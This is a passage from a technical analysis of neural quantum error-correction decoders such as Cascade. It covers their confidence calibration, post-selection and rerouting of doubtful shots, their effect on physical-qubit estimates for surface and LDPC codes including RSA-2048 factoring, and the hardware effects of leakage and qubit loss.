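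Matching decoders measure confidence by the complementary gap, the difference in weight between the best correction and the best one that implies the opposite answer. In the five-bit code, the two options weighed 9.2 and 13.8, so the gap is 4.6, which corresponds to a 1% chance of error. Computing the gap takes a second decoding. *Efficient Post-Selection for General Quantum LDPC Codes* (Lee, English and Bartlett, 2025) points out that codes with many logical qubits have far too many alternatives to check, up to 16.8 million for the Gross code. Cascade produces all twelve probabilities in the same pass as its answers.

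### Confidence away from the training noise

Gu and colleagues found that Cascade's probabilities on the 72-qubit bicycle code stay well calibrated at physical error rates far below the 0.55% used in training. This is surprising because the loss function trains the network to learn the probabilities that hold at the training error rate, and those probabilities change with the error rate.

In the earlier example of 200 four-fault errors and one three-fault error, a network trained at p = 1% should output "no flip" with 67% confidence, but at p = 0.1% that output is right only 17% of the time. More generally, lowering p from 0.55% to 0.1% changes the odds between two explanations by a factor of 5.5 for each fault by which they differ.

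Gu and colleagues offer a possible explanation: the network may estimate how noisy a shot was from the number of triggered checks and how they cluster, then adjust its confidence.

Results for another neural decoder partly support this. In *Soft information from neural-network logits and correlation-aware matching gaps*, Dentelski (2026) tested networks trained on a mixture of noise levels from 0.1% to 0.5%, without the noise level p as an input. On a distance-3 surface code, which is small enough to calculate the exact probabilities, the network's confidence at p = 0.5% was closer to the average over the mixture than to the correct value, so it was somewhat overconfident. Calibration depended on p most strongly at distance 5 and least at distance 9. Dentelski suggests that larger syndromes may carry more information about p, but has not tested this.

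### Discarding doubtful shots

Post-selection means discarding shots based on their syndromes. The strictest version rejects every shot where any check triggers. On the Gross code at p = 0.1%, a shot contains about 17 faults on average, and only about one in 25 million contains none. Selecting shots by the decoder's confidence instead can keep the many whose faults are easy to correct.

On the 72-qubit code at p = 0.55%, Gu and colleagues reached a logical error rate of about 2 × 10⁻³ per round while keeping about 95% of shots. The method of Lee and colleagues could keep only about 5% at the same error rate. Repeating a procedure until its result is accepted would take 1.05 attempts on average with Cascade and 20 with the older method.

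Lee and colleagues' method uses a decoder that groups possible faults into clusters around the triggered checks. The method rejects a shot if the clusters are too large, because large clusters leave less of the code to separate a harmless error from a logical flip. It needs only one decoding, but its decoder, a relative of BP+OSD, is less accurate than Cascade even before any shots are discarded, so the gap between 95% and 5% reflects Cascade's more accurate corrections as well as its better confidence estimates.

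The comparison also uses much noisier hardware than the main results, which are at p = 0.1%. At p = 0.1%, Lee and colleagues' method cuts the Gross code's error rate about a thousandfold by discarding 1% of shots, but at p = 0.3% it has to discard 19% for the same improvement.

In *Forced Gap Post-Selection for Quantum LDPC Codes and their Operations*, Wills, Yoder and Chuang (2026) report, after confirming it with Andi Gu, that Cascade's post-selected error rates apply to one particular logical qubit, not to the whole block. If the decision to discard also depends only on that qubit, a machine that needs all twelve logical qubits would keep fewer shots. If each qubit independently caused 5% of shots to be rejected, the machine would keep 54% of them. It would keep more if the same shots tend to be doubtful for several qubits.

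Newer methods also outperform the cluster-based one. Wills and colleagues run Relay once normally and then once for each logical quantity, forcing the opposite answer each time. They reject the shot if any forced answer is nearly as likely as the original. On the 72-qubit code at p = 0.1%, discarding 1% of shots gave an error rate of about 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ per round for the whole block, compared with about 10⁻⁵ for the cluster-based method.

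Carty, Noszko and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict when another decoder will fail. They report in *Graph Neural Post-selection for Quantum Error Correction* that discarding 10% of shots on the same code reduced errors about 3,700-fold, compared with 70-fold for the cluster-based method. Cascade's published post-selection figures are for higher noise levels and a single logical qubit, so they don't show how Cascade compares with these methods.

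### Where a machine can afford to start again

The most important use for post-selection is preparing magic states. A magic state is a specially prepared logical qubit that the machine uses up to perform a T gate. Because the machine prepares it separately from the data, a failed attempt wastes only time.

Distillation turns many noisy magic states into fewer, better ones. *A Resource Comparison of Logical T-State Preparation* (2026) describes how the machine keeps a batch only if its checks give the expected results. A newer method, cultivation, starts with one magic state in a small code, tests it repeatedly, and moves it into a larger code. The machine then discards the state if the decoder isn't confident enough.

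Post-selection also works when a researcher runs a short program many times to estimate an average, such as the energy of a molecule. Discarding doubtful runs improves the estimate but requires more runs.

Discarding doubtful results doesn't work for data in the middle of a long computation. A machine can't keep a backup copy of an unknown quantum state, so discarding one logical qubit usually means restarting the whole program. Even a small discard rate therefore makes long programs impractical. Gu and colleagues report that discarding 0.5% per round lowers the logical error rate by up to two orders of magnitude, but if rejections are independent, the chance of getting through R rounds without one is 0.995 to the power R.

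| Rounds | Chance of keeping the run | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 97% | 1.03 |
| 12 | 94% | 1.06 |
| 100 | 61% | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.67% | 150 |
| 10,000 | 1.7 × 10⁻²² | 6 × 10²¹ |

Stopping at the first doubtful round avoids some of the wasted work. Lee and colleagues do this by checking the clusters after each decoding window. For a 1,000-round program, stopping early would reduce the average total from about 150,000 rounds to 30,000, which is still 30 times the program's length.

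Even for magic states, a memory experiment can make post-selection look better than it is, because the final measurement of the data qubits gives the decoder extra information. Measuring a magic state this way would destroy it, so the machine has to keep or discard the state without that information.

Mehta, Menon and colleagues (2026), who include two of Cascade's authors, studied the effect in *The practical cost of magic state cultivation*. For one surface-code protocol at p = 0.1%, earlier simulations that included the final measurement had reached an error rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶. Without that measurement, the rate was 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ even when the machine rejected every attempt with a triggered check. Lowering the rate to 2 × 10⁻⁶ again increased the resources needed for the whole protocol about fivefold. For a small colour-code protocol, which uses a much larger final code, omitting the measurement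 made almost no difference.

Mehta and colleagues note that a neural decoder would have to learn to predict eventual failures from only the checks available when the decision is made. Cascade's 95% acceptance rate therefore doesn't apply directly to magic states.

### Rerouting doubtful shots with CoDecoder

Rerouting also works for data in the middle of a computation, because every shot still gets an answer. In CoDecoder, which Guang and colleagues published in October 2026, a small network decodes every shot first. The network's confidence is the difference between its scores for the best and second-best combinations of logical flips. If the confidence exceeds a threshold, the network's answer stands. Otherwise, a stronger decoder starts again from the original syndrome. The scores only have to rank the shots, so it doesn't matter that they are not calibrated probabilities.

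The combination is more accurate than the strong decoder alone if the small network makes fewer errors than the strong decoder would on the shots it keeps. It can meet this condition even if it is worse overall. The combination is faster if

$$T_{\text{small}} + T_{\text{handoff}} + q\,\kappa\,T_{\text{strong}} < T_{\text{strong}}$$

where each T is an average time per shot, q is the fraction of shots passed on, and κ is how much longer those shots take the strong decoder than average ones. For Cascade, κ is about 1 because it takes the same time for every shot. For the joint version of Relay, it is between 2.5 and 5.7.

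The table lists the failures on the 72-qubit code when the strong decoder is the team's rebuilt copy of Cascade. The tests used 11 million shots at p = 0.2% and 17 million at 0.3%.

| p | Shots passed on | Small network alone | Cascade copy alone | Rerouting | Rerouting with joint decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 10,398 | 8,074 | 7,986 | 6,597 |
| 0.3% | 10% | 112,101 | 75,979 | 75,740 | 65,189 |

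Rerouting alone reduces failures by only about 1% at p = 0.2% and 0.3% at p = 0.3%. The shots passed on include 96% to 97% of the copy's failures, so the shots the small network keeps contain few failures for it to correct.

The reductions of 18% and 14% come from an additional step. When the two networks disagree on a shot that was passed on, the system adds their scores for each of the 4,096 combinations of flips and picks the combination with the highest total. This can be one that neither network chose. Both networks had been wrong on about a third of the shots that this step corrects.

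In batches of 4,096 shots at p = 0.2%, rerouting took 0.73 µs per round on one graphics processor and 0.89 µs on another, compared with 12.0 and 7.3 µs for the copy alone. On the first processor, the small network took 0.44 µs, and sending 2% of shots to a decoder that needed 12 µs added 0.24 µs. Handoff accounted for most of the rest.

These times do not include the joint decision. When the joint decision was included, the system used slower software for the small network and took 1.36 to 1.71 µs per round at p = 0.2%. The sub-microsecond times and the 18% reduction in failures therefore come from different tests.

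For single shots at p = 0.2%, rerouting lowers the average time on the first processor from 1.7 to 0.17 milliseconds. Some of this gain may arise because the test used a slow copy of Cascade. The copy takes about 290 µs per round, whereas Gu and colleagues report about 40 µs for their own networks. When Guang and colleagues ran the copy with faster software, rerouting still cut the time per shot by at least a factor of 2.3. Rerouting makes the slowest shots take longer, because they pass through both networks. On the 72-qubit code, the time exceeded by only one shot in a thousand rises by 7% to 19%.

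On the Gross code, the team combined a small network with the joint version of Relay. Passing 2% of shots to Relay reduced failures from 472 to 234, and the combination was almost nine times faster than Relay alone.

### Confident mistakes and unfamiliar noise

Neither method can catch an error that the network makes with high confidence. If Cascade has the hidden weakness discussed earlier and confidently misreads a few rare sets of faults, those shots will pass every reasonable cutoff and limit how far discarding can lower the error rate. A calibration test is unlikely to reveal such rare mistakes.

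A network's confidence estimates may work well on a small code but not on a larger one. Dentelski compared networks with correlated matching on surface codes at p = 0.5%, discarding the least confident 10% of shots for each decoder. Matching had 1.48 times the network's error rate at distance 5, but 0.44 times at distance 9. Gu and colleagues' post-selection results are for the 72-qubit code, the smallest of their three bicycle codes.

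Rerouting can also fail because the stronger decoder does worse than the small network on the shots it receives. In a test on the 72-qubit code at p = 0.1%, the small network's least confident 0.29% of shots contained 344 of its 348 failures. But the joint version of Relay failed on 469 of the same shots, so rerouting them raised the total number of failures from 348 to 473.

Real noise also changes over time and can differ from the noise used in training. *Decoder Model Compatibility Provides Information beyond the Logical Gap* (Hoyt, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes data from IBM and Google machines. On IBM's hardware, the pattern of triggered checks drifted between successive periods of data collection, while the decoder's noise model stayed fixed.

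If the model were exact, two shots with the same confidence would be equally likely to fail, however unusual their syndromes. Hoyt and colleagues found that they could choose which shots to discard more effectively by also penalising syndromes to which the model assigns low probability. On Google's distance-5 surface code, this penalty reduced the error rate among the kept shots by 75% (95% confidence interval 51% to 100%) when they discarded 90% of shots. On a distance-9 IBM code that protects against one type of flip, the reduction was 29% when they discarded 15%.

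Those experiments used matching, but a network trained on simulated noise could have the same problem. Gu and colleagues tested Cascade's calibration at different strengths of one kind of noise, so their tests don't show how it would respond to drift or to errors that affect many qubits at once. A rise in noise would also slow a decoder that reroutes doubtful shots, because more shots would fall below the threshold. At p = 0.3%, where Guang and colleagues pass on 10% of shots, the batched time on the first processor rises from 0.73 to 1.71 µs per round.

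## What the result means for the number of qubits needed

A more accurate decoder saves qubits because a smaller code can reach the same logical error rate. Gu and colleagues report a saving of about 40% over ordinary matching for surface codes and conclude that published estimates of the resources quantum computing needs may be too high. The average saving over correlated matching is probably closer to 7%, and several recent estimates already assume a decoder at least as accurate as correlated matching.

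### Where the 40% comes from

At p = 0.2%, Gu and colleagues reach a logical error rate of about 10⁻⁹ with Cascade at distance 15, while ordinary matching needs distance 19. A distance-d surface-code patch has 2d² − 1 physical qubits, so Cascade needs 449 per logical qubit and matching needs 721. Cascade therefore needs 272 (38%) fewer qubits, which the preprint rounds to 40%.

A smaller distance also saves time, because a logical operation on a surface code usually takes about d rounds. At distance 15, it would take about four-fifths as long as at distance 19. The number of qubits multiplied by the running time would therefore fall by about half.

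### The saving over correlated matching

The fitted values of Λ allow a similar estimate for correlated matching. If P_L = A Λ^(−(d+1)/2), and A is the same for both decoders, the distance d′ that correlated matching needs to equal Cascade at distance 15 follows from

$$\frac{d'+1}{2} = 8\times\frac{\ln 8.4}{\ln 7.8} \approx 8.3$$

This gives d′ ≈ 15.6. Surface codes normally have odd distances, so a designer using correlated matching might need distance 17, with 577 qubits. Cascade would then save 22%, the most it can save at this size.

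Cascade would usually not reduce the number of qubits needed. At distance 15, it makes about 1.8 times fewer errors than correlated matching under these assumptions, but increasing the distance by two reduces errors by a factor of 7.8. Both decoders therefore need the same distance for roughly 70% of possible target error rates. Averaged over all targets, Cascade would save about 7% of the qubits.

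These figures assume equal prefactors, which is only roughly right. The same calculation gives a distance of 20.2 for ordinary matching, while the preprint reports 19. Even so, most of the 40% reduction clearly comes from improving on ordinary matching, which correlated matching had already done in 2013. Correlated matching alone would save about 237 of the 272 qubits.

### Stricter targets

Gu and colleagues argue that the advantage grows as the target error rate falls towards the 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹² that large algorithms need. The table extends the fitted lines to lower targets, starting from the reported distances of 15 and 19. The extrapolated distances are fractional so that rounding doesn't hide the trend.

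| Target error rate | Distance, Cascade | Distance, correlated matching | Distance, matching | Saving over correlated matching | Saving over matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 15.0 | 15.6 | 19.0 | 7% | 38% |
| 10⁻¹² | 21.5 | 22.3 | 27.6 | 7% | 39% |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 28.0 | 29.0 | 36.2 | 7% | 40% |

The number of qubits saved per logical qubit, relative to ordinary matching, grows from 272 to about 1,050, but the percentage saved hardly changes. With a constant Λ, the number of qubits needed is roughly proportional to 1/(ln Λ)², so the ratio between two decoders' qubit counts soon becomes nearly constant.

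Most resource estimates assume p = 0.1%, where Gu and colleagues give no surface-code Λ for Cascade. If Λ doubles when p halves, as in the standard formula, it would be 10 for matching, 15.6 for correlated matching and 16.8 for Cascade. At strict targets, Cascade would then need about 33% fewer qubits than matching and 5% fewer than correlated matching. If the waterfall makes Λ rise faster than that, the savings would be closer to those in the table.

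### Why Rapids saves more

Jin and colleagues report a larger saving for Rapids, the version of Cascade for dedicated chips. They calculate that union-find would need a distance of about 31 to match Rapids at distance 19. Union-find would then need 1,921 physical qubits per logical qubit, while Rapids would need 721, which is 62% fewer.

The saving is larger mainly because union-find is a much weaker decoder than matching, and partly because of the noise model. Under SI1000 noise at p = 0.15%, union-find's Λ is only about 2.5, so increasing the distance by two cuts its logical error rate by only that factor. Union-find needs six such increases to make up Rapids' 240-fold lead, since 2.5⁶ is about 240.

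Rapids makes nearly 10 times fewer errors than ordinary matching, whose Λ in the same test is 3.5. By the same calculation, matching would need a distance of about 23, or 1,057 qubits, and Rapids would need roughly 30% fewer. The saving over correlated matching would be smaller and might be zero.

The 62% is still a fair comparison for a superconducting machine that would otherwise have to use union-find to decode fast enough. It can't be added to Cascade's 40% because the two figures have different baselines.

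### Estimates that use the distance formula

RSA-2048 is a common form of encryption, and breaking it means factoring a number 2,048 bits long. This task has become a standard benchmark for how large a useful quantum computer must be. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, Gidney and Ekerå (2019) estimated that it would take 20 million physical qubits, assuming a gate error rate of 0.1%, a round of error correction every microsecond and a reaction time of 10 microseconds.

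Beverland, Murali and colleagues at Microsoft estimated in *Assessing requirements to scale to practical quantum advantage* (2022) that three applications would need from hundreds of thousands to millions of physical qubits. Gu and colleagues cite both estimates as examples of work that assumes a Λ of about 10 at p = 0.1%, which suits ordinary matching.

*Assessing the Requirements for Industry Relevant Quantum Computation* (2024) describes how Microsoft's software for such estimates includes the assumption in its model of the error-correcting code, through a threshold and a prefactor. These determine the distance needed to stay within the program's error budget, and the distance sets the number of physical qubits and the duration of each operation. A better decoder can change the estimate only by changing the threshold or the prefactor.

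The formula is still in use. *Assessing Finite Scalability in Early Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computing for Homogeneous Catalysts* (2025), which estimates the resources needed to simulate chemical catalysts, sets the threshold at 1% and counts 2d² physical qubits per logical qubit.

Gu and colleagues have a good case about estimates of this kind. By the calculation above, replacing matching with Cascade would shrink surface-code patches by about a third at p = 0.1%. But correlated matching would shrink them by about 30%, so these estimates were already too high before Cascade.

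### Gidney's estimate of under a million

*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) kept the hardware assumptions of the 2019 estimate and reduced the number of qubits needed from 20 million to under a million. The estimated running time rose from eight hours to less than a week. The reduction in qubits came mainly from more compact arithmetic, denser storage for idle logical qubits, and a way to make magic states with fewer resources.

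The estimate starts with the logical error rate the algorithm can tolerate. One run uses fewer than 1,600 logical qubits and takes about 12 hours, or 43 billion rounds at one per microsecond, so there are about 6.9 × 10¹³ chances for a logical qubit to fail. At a logical error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per qubit per round, about 93% of runs finish without a logical error. Based on Gidney's error curves, reaching that rate requires a code distance of 25.

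Those curves come from *Yoked surface codes* (2023). Gidney, Newman and colleagues simulated surface codes with correlated matching, then fitted formulas based on the number of lightest failure paths and used them to predict error rates much lower than those they simulated. The estimate therefore combines simulation with distance-based extrapolation, and the simulations already include the benefit of correlated matching.

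Reaching a logical error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ at distance 25 implies a Λ of about 12 if the prefactor is 0.1. This is higher than the 10 in the older estimates, even though Gidney made the curves more pessimistic out of concern that rounding had made the earlier fit too favourable.

The machine has three regions:

| Region | Logical qubits or patches | Physical qubits for each | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
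| Cold storage | 1,280 | 430 | 550,400 | 61% |
| Hot storage | 131 | 1,352 | 177,112 | 20% |
| Compute region | 126 | 1,352 | 170,352 | 19% |
| Whole machine | | | 897,864 | 100% |

Hot storage holds logical qubits that the program is about to use, in ordinary surface-code patches. Each patch takes 2(d + 1)² physical qubits, which leaves a small gap between neighbours. Cold storage packs idle logical qubits about three times as densely. The compute region has six magic-state factories and space for joining patches to perform logical operations.

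### From one million qubits to 600,000

Marin Ivezic, a security consultant, applied the 40% saving to Gidney's machine in an analysis for PostQuantum. If the saving carried over to such a design, the number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 would fall from under a million to "potentially under 600,000". Ivezic added that Cascade's results come from simulations with idealised noise and that real hardware might weaken the waterfall effect.

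The main problem is the baseline. Ivezic treats Gidney's 2025 estimate as assuming ordinary matching and a Λ of about 10, but the error curves in Gidney's paper come from correlated matching. Gu and colleagues attribute those assumptions to the older estimates and don't mention Gidney's 2025 paper.

Shrinking Gidney's patches by 40% would mean reducing their distance from 25 to 19. Reaching a logical error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ at that distance with the same prefactor would require Λ to rise from about 12 to about 25. At p = 0.1%, the standard formula gives a Λ of about 17 for Cascade and about 16 for correlated matching, so most of the difference between 12 and 17 comes from Gidney's cautious fit and differences between the simulations, rather than from a better decoder.

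A smaller code distance would directly shrink both hot storage and the compute region, because the compute region's factories and routing area are made of the same kind of patches as hot storage.

Not all of the work of making magic states would shrink with the code distance. Cultivating one T state takes about 30,000 qubit-rounds (physical qubits multiplied by rounds), whatever the distance of the surrounding patches. Each factory needs eight T states per batch, so cultivation would take about 25 rounds in a distance-19 factory, which has fewer qubits, compared with 15 at distance 25. The factory's other steps would drop from 100 rounds to 76, more than making up for the difference. Magic states therefore don't prevent a smaller machine in Gidney's design.

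Cold storage is harder to judge, and it accounts for most of the qubits. It uses yoked surface codes, which protect a grid of small patches with extra parity checks, called yokes, along whole rows and columns. If a yoke shows an error, the decoder uses its confidence in each patch to decide which one probably failed. Checking both rows and columns multiplies the distance of each patch by four. *Trident* (2026), a study of how to operate such storage, gives a patch distance of 11, compared with about 25 without yokes.

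A better decoder would help these patches too, but the steps between sizes are coarser. Reducing the patch distance from 11 to 9 lowers the effective distance from 44 to 36, which is far more than a slightly better decoder can make up for. A designer could capture part of the gain by adjusting other settings, such as the number of patches per yoke, but would still need the yokes and the space to measure them.

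Yoked storage also relies heavily on accurate confidence estimates. Gidney and colleagues obtained theirs from the complementary gap of a matching decoder. Nobody has tested whether Cascade's probabilities are reliable enough for this use.

The next table shows how these assumptions affect the total.

| Assumption | Hot storage and compute region | Cold storage | Whole machine |
|---|---|---|---|
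| Gidney's estimate | 347,000 | 550,000 | 898,000 |
| Distance 23 instead of 25, cold storage unchanged | 296,000 | 550,000 | 846,000 |
| 7% saving everywhere | 323,000 | 512,000 | 835,000 |
| 40% saving, cold storage unchanged | 208,000 | 550,000 | 759,000 |
| 40% saving everywhere | 208,000 | 330,000 | 539,000 |

Only the last row gives a total below Ivezic's 600,000 qubits. A total of 835,000 to 850,000 seems more likely for a decoder as accurate as Cascade. The saving would then be smaller than the 100,000 qubits that Gidney added as slack when rounding the estimate up to a million.

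Speed is another obstacle because Cascade, on a graphics processor, is too slow for the one-microsecond rounds that Gidney assumes. On a machine with one round per millisecond, Gidney's five-day computation would take more than 13 years. Rapids is fast enough at distance 19, but Jin and colleagues have not built a circuit for distance 25.

### IBM's bicycle architecture

Estimates for quantum LDPC codes rarely use the surface-code formula. In *Tour de gross*, Yoder, Schoute and colleagues (2025) designed a complete machine around the Gross code and its 288-qubit relative, the two-gross code. They estimate that it could run programs with about ten times as many logical qubits as a surface-code machine with the same number of physical qubits.

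They simulated each type of logical operation separately. The table gives the error rate of each whole operation for the Gross code at p = 0.1%.

| Operation | Length in rounds | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Idling | 1 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Measurement within one block | 15 | 10⁻⁵ |
| Measurement across two blocks | 15 | 2 × 10⁻³ |

The idling rate is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per round for each of the twelve logical qubits, almost the same as Cascade's. Using Cascade for storage would therefore barely change IBM's estimate.

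Logical operations are far less reliable than idling. A measurement within a block fails about 400 times as often as 15 rounds of idling, and a measurement between two blocks fails about 80,000 times as often. At p = 0.1%, a program on the Gross code would fail on average after about 500 measurements between blocks.

A better decoder could matter much more here, as NVIDIA's hundredfold gain over Relay-BP in a simulated logical measurement suggests.

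Any saving would also come in large steps. A Gross-code module has 400 physical qubits, including those needed for logical measurements and a connection to another module, and the two-gross version has 768. Better decoding would save qubits only when it made the smaller code good enough for the task, and the saving would then be 48%.

The estimates for the two-gross code are less certain. Yoder and colleagues give error rates of 10⁻¹¹ for measurements within a block and 10⁻⁹ for those between blocks, but say they assumed these values without data. Beverland and colleagues at IBM later developed error curves in *Fail fast* to support the architecture's estimates.

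### Pinnacle and mitten codes

The lowest of these estimates for RSA-2048 comes from the company Iceberg Quantum. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) puts the requirement at under 100,000 physical qubits, a tenth of Gidney's figure. It assumes the same error rate, round time and reaction time as Gidney but allows connections between distant qubits. Its largest code has distance 24 and stores 16 logical qubits in 510 data qubits.

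They fitted their simulated error rates with the formula

$$P_L = \frac{A}{k}\left(\frac{p}{B}\right)^{d/2+C}$$

where k is the number of logical qubits in a block and $P_L$ is the error rate per logical qubit per logical cycle, which lasts d + 2 rounds. For logical measurements, they found A = 6.2, B = 1.58% and C = 0.47. At p = 0.1% and distance 24, this gives about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. If B were 1%, the threshold in the usual surface-code formula, the result would be about 300 times higher.

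The fit already assumes an excellent decoder. Webster and colleagues found the most likely error with an exact solver, which is much too slow for a working machine. They leave developing a fast decoder to future work. For Pinnacle, a decoder like Cascade would therefore mainly help make the existing estimate achievable.

The estimate also involves a long extrapolation. The data for logical measurements come from codes of distance 4, 6 and 10, and the formula extends them to distance 24.

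Decoding could still improve, because the solver used only one type of check. One of Pinnacle's smaller applications, simulating electrons on a 32 × 32 grid with the Fermi–Hubbard model, takes 2,050 logical qubits and about eight million logical cycles. With the distance-16 code, a run would have about 0.5 logical errors on average, so Webster and colleagues chose distance 24 and estimated that the application would need 213,000 physical qubits. If decoding both types of check together made logical errors ten times rarer, distance 16 would be enough, and the total would fall by 39%, to about 131,000, based on their block sizes.

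Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid most of the extrapolation by measuring very low error rates directly. They built their telescoping decoder for mitten codes, a new family of quantum LDPC codes. One mitten code stores 60 logical qubits in 300 data qubits and fails about once in 10¹¹ rounds per block at p = 0.1%. Counting check qubits, it needs nine physical qubits per logical qubit, compared with 24 for the Gross code. They also simulated 15 billion logical measurements on a larger code and saw two failures. These simulations leave out errors on idle qubits. Each check also involves nine data qubits instead of six, which would make the hardware harder to build.

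Switching from a surface code to an LDPC code saves far more qubits than changing the surface code's decoder, but the saving depends on having a decoder that can take advantage of the LDPC code.

### Have requirements been overestimated?

The answer depends on where an estimate gets its logical error rates.

| Estimate | Result | Source of the logical error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | 20 million qubits for RSA-2048 | Distance formula, Λ about 10 |
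| Beverland and colleagues at Microsoft | Hundreds of thousands to millions for three applications | Distance formula, Λ about 10 |
| Gidney | Under a million for RSA-2048 | Fits to simulations with correlated matching |
| Yoder and colleagues | Ten times the logical qubits of a surface-code machine | Simulations of each operation, with some values assumed |
| Webster and colleagues | Under 100,000 for RSA-2048 | Fits to simulations with an exact solver |

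For surface codes, the evidence suggests that Cascade modestly reduces the estimated number of qubits needed. The large saving applies to estimates that assume ordinary matching, and Gidney's newer estimate has already replaced the best known of these. Compared with correlated matching, Cascade's advantage is usually too small to change the required code distance.

The argument for a larger reduction depends on quantum LDPC codes. The lowest estimates are achievable only with an accurate decoder that can keep up with the machine, and a designer would have to choose a much larger code with BP+OSD than with Cascade. The saving could therefore be far more than 40% compared with what machines could have decoded in early 2026, though it could be close to zero compared with what the published estimates assumed.

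Two measurements would help settle whether Cascade reduces the number of qubits needed. The first is Λ for Cascade and correlated matching at p = 0.1% and distances of 19 to 25, under the same noise. If correlated matching has a Λ of 15.6, Cascade would need a Λ of about 20 to reduce the distance from 25 to 23, whatever the exact target error rate. The second is Cascade's error rate near 10⁻¹⁵, which is more than four orders of magnitude below its lowest measured value and too far to rely on extrapolating the steep curve.

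The third is Cascade's error rate during logical operations on the Gross code. Yoder and colleagues estimate that a magnetism simulation of scientific interest would need only about 8,000 physical qubits if p were 0.07%. Interpolating between their results at 0.1% and 0.01% gives a failure rate for measurements between blocks that is about five times lower at 0.07% than at 0.1%. A decoder that reduced these failures fivefold could therefore make the simulation possible on qubits with today's best error rates. It would not be enough to break RSA-2048, because even a hundredfold reduction would allow only about 50,000 such measurements before a failure, and Gidney's algorithm uses 6.5 billion three-qubit logic gates.

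## From simulation to real quantum machines

Gu and colleagues tested Cascade only on simulated memory experiments, in which faults are independent, all qubits are equally noisy and the noise never changes. None of these assumptions holds on real machines. The table lists the main differences between the April simulations and a working quantum computer.

| Missing from the simulations | Possible effect | Would retraining help? | Data needed |
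|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | One leaked qubit disturbs many gates | Yes | Simulations that include leakage, or hardware shots |
| Qubit loss | A missing qubit makes its checks random | Yes, especially if the machine reports losses | Simulated losses with those reports |
| Errors that strike many qubits at once | A limit that larger codes may not lower | Probably little | Recorded bursts, which are rare |
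| Drifting noise | The training data go out of date | Yes, if repeated | Recent syndromes from the machine |
| Logical gates | Errors spread between code blocks | Yes, and it is essential | Simulations of each type of operation |

The mix of errors differs too. The simulations make bit flips, phase flips and Y errors equally likely. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) reports that errors on idle qubits are mainly phase flips on Helios, a trapped-ion computer built by Quantinuum. Cascade could learn a different mix from new simulations. Differences between individual qubits are harder to learn, because its convolutional layers apply the same weights at every site. Adding each qubit's error rate as an input might solve this, but Gu and colleagues didn't test it.

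### Leakage

The best evidence on leakage comes from experiments with colour codes on Helios, reported in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, 2026). Each ion stores a qubit in two energy levels but can leak into six others nearby and stay there until the machine resets it. Untreated leakage made up about a quarter of the error in a two-qubit gate.

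To treat leakage, the team's check circuit regularly swaps data qubits with check qubits, which the machine then measures and resets. Lasers also pump leaked ions back into the two qubit levels, reducing the leaked population 6.5-fold in three cycles. Adding the lasers to the swaps cut the logical error rate by a factor of four at distance 3 and eight at distance 5. A simulation without leakage could therefore greatly underestimate the logical error rate of a machine that doesn't treat it.

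The team estimates that leakage still accounts for 41% of the machine's error budget, even with both treatments. Most of this is now ordinary random errors, because the lasers return an ion to the qubit levels without restoring its original state. Cascade already handles such errors. Retraining could help with ions that stay leaked, because a decoder that doesn't model leakage has to treat the errors from one such ion as several separate faults.

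### Neural decoders on Helios data

Lavasani and colleagues also used the experiment to compare decoders. A distance-7 colour code stores one logical qubit in 37 data qubits and needs 36 check qubits. Each shot ran for 20 rounds. The team decoded all the data afterwards, but fed the syndromes to three of the decoders one round at a time to measure their speed.

Besides Tesseract, the comparison included Frontier, which works through the possible faults in order and keeps only the most likely partial explanations. The two neural decoders were a convolutional network and a transformer.

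| | Shots | Tesseract | Frontier | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures, distance 3 | 15,840 | 178 | 166 | 171 | 172 |
| Failures, distance 5 | 21,600 | 17 | 18 | 37 | 29 |
| Failures, distance 7 | 29,000 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Λ on the machine | | 12 | 11 | 7 | 8 |
| Λ on simulated data | | 12.1 | 9.9 | 8.7 | 9.3 |

The widely quoted Λ of 12 was measured with Tesseract, and its uncertainty is about +3 and −2 because only three shots failed at distance 7. At distance 5, the convolutional network failed more than twice as often as Tesseract, although Lavasani and colleagues describe the neural networks' performance as comparable to that of the other decoders. The gap also appeared in tests on Helios's emulator, a detailed simulation of the machine, where the convolutional network had 2.4 times Tesseract's error rate over 3.8 million shots at distance 7.

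This network is the closest there is to a hardware test of Cascade. It uses the same kind of convolutional block, and the team cites Cascade as a motivation. It was also trained in a similar way, on emulator data with four times the machine's real noise. It then decoded the hardware data without further training, so the step from high simulated noise to lower real noise worked. But it fell further behind Tesseract than Cascade did on simulated surface codes. The codes, noise and training all differ, so the cause is unclear.

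The emulator may be part of the problem. At the error rates measured on the emulator, the distance-5 hardware run should have produced about 25 failures for the convolutional network and 18 for Tesseract, but it produced 37 and 17. Chance could explain some of the difference, but the network may have learned details of the emulator that don't match the machine. Lavasani and colleagues point out that the emulator only approximates coherent errors, which are small unwanted rotations that can build up over time.

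The Harvard researchers suggest fine-tuning the networks on hardware data, but there is little of it. Each convolutional network had a training pool of about 418 million simulated shots, while the whole experiment produced 66,440 real ones.

On a graphics processor, the convolutional network took 0.52 milliseconds per round at distance 7. That is about ten times faster than Helios produces rounds, so live decoding looks feasible.

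### Qubit loss

Neutral-atom machines sometimes lose an atom. Later gates have no effect on the missing qubit, and checks that involve it can give random results until the machine replaces the atom. If the decoder gets no information about the loss, its input contains a cluster of unexplained errors.

Knowing which qubits are lost makes errors much easier to correct. In the five-bit code, three unnoticed flips cause a failure, but if we know that bits 1 to 4 are lost, bit 5 still gives the stored value. Similarly, some surface-code circuits can fail after about d/2 ordinary errors, but only after d detected losses.

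In *Neural-Network Decoders for Qubit Loss*, Staples, Fu and colleagues (2026) adapted Cascade's design to use this information. Each measurement now has three possible results (0, 1 or lost), and the network also receives the noise level and the share of errors that are losses.

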